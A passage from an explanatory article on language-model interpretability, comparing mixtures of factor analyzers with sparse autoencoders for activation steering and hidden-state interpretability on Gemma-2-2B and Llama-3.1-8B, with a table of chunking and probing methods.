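At $\alpha = 1$, this would be the same as grafting an average over all the neurons. The researchers used values from 0.15 to 0.8, which keep some of the original state. They steered with 250 random centres or features per layer, had the model continue the words "I think that", and used another language model to grade the text for the concept and for fluency.

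On Gemma-2-2B, the mixtures roughly doubled the SAEs' median score. On Llama-3.1-8B, they improved it by about a third overall, despite weak results at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. The centres also seem to work as target points rather than directions. In a separate test with the largest Gemma mixture, adding multiples of a centre to the activations, instead of moving them towards it, cut the average score from 0.24 to 0.124.

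Under the formula, moving a state towards a target with $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the strength of everything specific to the original state, including concepts unrelated to the target. The mixtures' text was somewhat less fluent on average, and their total scores were higher because the text expressed the concept more strongly. The grader judged each method against descriptions of that method's own units, so the SAEs and the mixtures were tested on different concepts.

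### How much of a state people can interpret

The most striking difference was in interpretability. Shafran and colleagues broke 50 hidden states per method into their parts and calculated the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

The researchers used different tests of interpretability for the two methods. A language model judged the SAE features, counting a feature as interpretable if its existing description related to the text. Graduate students judged the local parts of the mixture by comparing a state with the ten nearest to it within the region and the ten farthest away. They counted a part as interpretable if the state shared a clear concept with the nearest ten that the farthest ten lacked. The second test is probably easier to pass, because it needs no description in advance and similar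 states tend to come from similar texts.

The way the total is calculated also favours the mixtures. A mixture splits each state into only two parts, a centre and a local offset, and the centre is likely to be a long vector because it includes whatever all hidden states have in common. One good description of a centre can therefore account for much of the total. Applying the neighbour test to SAE features too would show how much of the gap remains. The mixtures do give a much shorter description of each state, which helps anyone who has to read it.

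### The methods side by side

The table compares the three chunking methods, discrete sequence chunking (DSC), PA and UCD, with the alternatives.

| Method | Labels needed | Unit found | Concepts that occur together | Use of time | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | None | A string for a whole hidden state, or a sequence of such strings | One string covers the combination | Merges strings that often follow one another | Grafting average states, not strings, changed predictions in small networks |
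| PA | Yes | A region around an average, on selected neurons | Regions can overlap, but other concepts widen them | None, unless the analyst shifts the labels | Examples of grafting and freezing in LLaMA-3-8B, without success rates |
| UCD | None | The average direction of a group of states | One vector per state | None | None |
| Linear probe | Yes | A direction with a threshold | A separate probe for each concept | None | Steering along probe directions works, but weakly |
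| SAE | None to train; labels help to choose features | Directions that add up in varying amounts | Several features at once, with some absorption | None in the standard version; Temporal Feature Analysis adds it | Changing features alters outputs, but they locate variables no better than neurons in the benchmark |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | None to train; labels choose the parts to swap | A centre and a few local directions | Usually one region, with the rest in the local part | None | Beats SAEs at locating variables and usually at steering |
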